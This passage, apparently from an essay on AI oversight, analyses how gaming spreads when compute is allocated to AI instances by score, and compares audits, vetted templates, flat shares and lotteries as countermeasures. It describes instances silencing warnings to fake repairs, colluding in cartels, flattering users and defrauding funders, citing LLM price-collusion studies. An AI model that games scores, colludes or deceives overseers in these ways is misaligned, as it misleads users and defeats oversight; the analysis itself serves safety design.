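The price system can also go wrong. Qi and colleagues note that Baum found adjustable bids could cause speculative bubbles. They let each new agent bid slightly more than its competitors once, so that it got a trial, and then fixed that bid permanently. This worked better than several other rules they tried, including letting the language model choose its bids.

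Conservation doesn't eliminate every conspiracy either. Qi and colleagues prove that a group of colluding agents goes bankrupt if the group loses money in its dealings with outsiders, and so does every smaller group that might remain as members fail. If one of these groups at least breaks even, it may survive and could even become a monopoly. To test one possible monopolist, they took a population of specialists with one tool each and added an agent with access to every tool. That agent multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single agent, while the most successful specialists grew to between five and eight. This is reassuring about ordinary competition, but the agent wasn't trying to form a cartel.

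Other simulations give more reason to worry about cartels. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) reviews a 2023 study in which GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms. Prices drifted above the competitive level even when the agents couldn't communicate, and came close to cartel prices when they could. In a 2024 study of firms that sold several products, agents divided the markets among themselves without being told to collude. If the lineages that repair databases did the same, they could get far more compute from the allocator than the work needed, much like Niskanen's bureau.

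Miller and Drexler expected fraud and monopoly to remain problems. A central system could stop fraud only if it understood every promise that programs made to one another and could tell whether they had kept it. Miller and Drexler hoped instead that buyers would become wary, and that honest sellers would build reputations under names that no other program could use. They also expected a market to undersupply public goods, which benefit programs that haven't paid for them. An instance that wrote a repair guide for the whole fleet might go broke because nobody had to pay for the guide.

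A singleton could make its funding harder to exploit by giving the money to users and letting them choose which lineage repairs their software. Users whose programs keep crashing would soon switch to another lineage. But silenced warnings might mislead users too, at least until the next crash, and lineages would have more reason to flatter them.

### Copying only from a vetted template

The allocator can also keep distributing compute by score but make every new copy from a template that it has examined thoroughly. In the honest-and-gaming example, a gaming instance that lasts ten rounds would still grow to about six times as large as an honest one that started at the same size, but it would leave no descendants when the allocator retired it. This keeps any gaming that instances pick up after the template is made from passing to new copies, for much the same reason that regular resets do.

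Checking a template also takes less compute than checking a fleet. Suppose a thorough check takes as much compute as 5,000 instances use in a round. If 1,000 instances then run from that template for 50 rounds, the check adds only 10% to the compute they use.

Instances lose as much learning as they do with resets, unless the allocator sometimes makes a new template from an experienced instance. In the earlier reset example, which drew each new template at random from the top-scoring tenth, the chance that a gaming instance became a template within five cycles was about three in four. If an examination catches 95% of gaming candidates and passes all honest ones, that chance falls to about 8%.

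How the allocator picks candidates matters a great deal. If it examines the highest scorer first and works down the list until one passes, it will examine all the gaming instances before any honest one. That example had 25 gaming instances in a fleet of 1,000. If each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 72% chance that at least one did, and the first to pass would become the template for the whole fleet. Choosing candidates at random from all instances that do acceptable work would be much safer, though the fleet would inherit fewer of the best workers' skills.

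### Flat shares and lotteries

All kinds of gaming spread more slowly if the score determines less of the allocation. Suppose the allocator reassigns only 10% of each lineage's compute by score. The odds of gaming then grow by about 2% a round instead of 20%, and gaming instances take about 238 rounds to pass half the population instead of 26. Exceptional honest instances also spread more slowly. Those that score 13 at first gain only about 3% a round on ordinary instances, instead of 30%.

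This delay is most useful when combined with audits. When gaming grows by 2% a round, the allocator has to catch only about one gaming instance in 50 each round to make gaming shrink. If it catches 5%, a variant that it catches half as often also shrinks. The same variant took over when the allocator relied on 25% audits alone. Checking 5% of the instances would take about 5% of the hardware, so an allocator that can accept slow improvement could control gaming with far fewer audits.

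A pure lottery picks the instances to copy at random instead of by score, so gaming spreads only by luck or because more instances discover it. If 0.1% of honest instances took up gaming each round and none gave it up, gaming would reach half the population after about 693 rounds on average, compared with about 29 under proportional allocation. Fixed shares also remove the reason to lobby for compute, just as seniority rules give flight attendants no reason to lobby. But instances that do poor work are as likely to be copied as those that do good work, so the fleet improves only if instances learn or the allocator improves them directly.

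A compromise is to hold the lottery among all instances that score above a minimum. With a minimum of 9, honest instances that score 10 and gaming instances that score 12 have equal chances, so inflating a score past the minimum gains nothing. Gaming can still help an instance qualify, as it does here for the gaming instances, whose real usefulness is only 7.

Most of the evidence from research funding comes from modelling. The grant-lottery simulation by Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens suggests that a lottery should decide both which instances the allocator copies and how much compute they get, and that it works best when combined with some check of quality.

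Baum and Durdanovic's experiments show how much a lottery can hurt performance. When they chose the winner of each auction at random, with chances proportional to the bids, the economy never solved a puzzle of more than six blocks, even with the function that counted correct blocks. That lottery decided which agent acted at every step of a long task, where one bad move could undo earlier progress. A lottery that only decided which instances to copy would probably do less damage, but it would still lose some of the benefit of choosing well.

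### Choosing a combination

| Design | Gaming it stops or slows | Main cost | What can still spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Any kind the auditor can recognize | Compute for checks, and honest instances deleted by mistake | Gaming that audits seldom catch |
| Difference credit | Taking credit and hindering rivals | Extra runs or estimates of what would have happened | Making others dependent, or inflating the group's score |
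| Team scores | Taking credit and hindering within a team | Less information about each instance | Free-riding, or hindering other teams |
| Conserved currency | Self-reward and mutual praise | An economy that small errors can break | Fraud against the funder, and cartels |
| Vetted template | Habits acquired after vetting | Lost or delayed learning | Any gaming in the template itself |
| Flat shares or lotteries | Every kind, by slowing its spread | Slower real improvement | Gaming that instances keep rediscovering |

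For the repair fleet, a sensible combination would be a vetted template, mostly flat shares, and a modest number of audits of old repairs. Difference credit and a conserved currency would add little, because the instances work separately and the problem is what the allocator rewards. They would be more useful in a fleet whose instances work together on large projects, where it is easier to take credit for others' work.

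This combination gives up most of the speed that made allocation by score attractive. It also depends on the audits and the examination of the template, since flat shares only delay the problem. If neither check can distinguish a repaired fault from a silenced warning, the allocator may spread the habit of silencing warnings more slowly, but it still can't select for real repairs.
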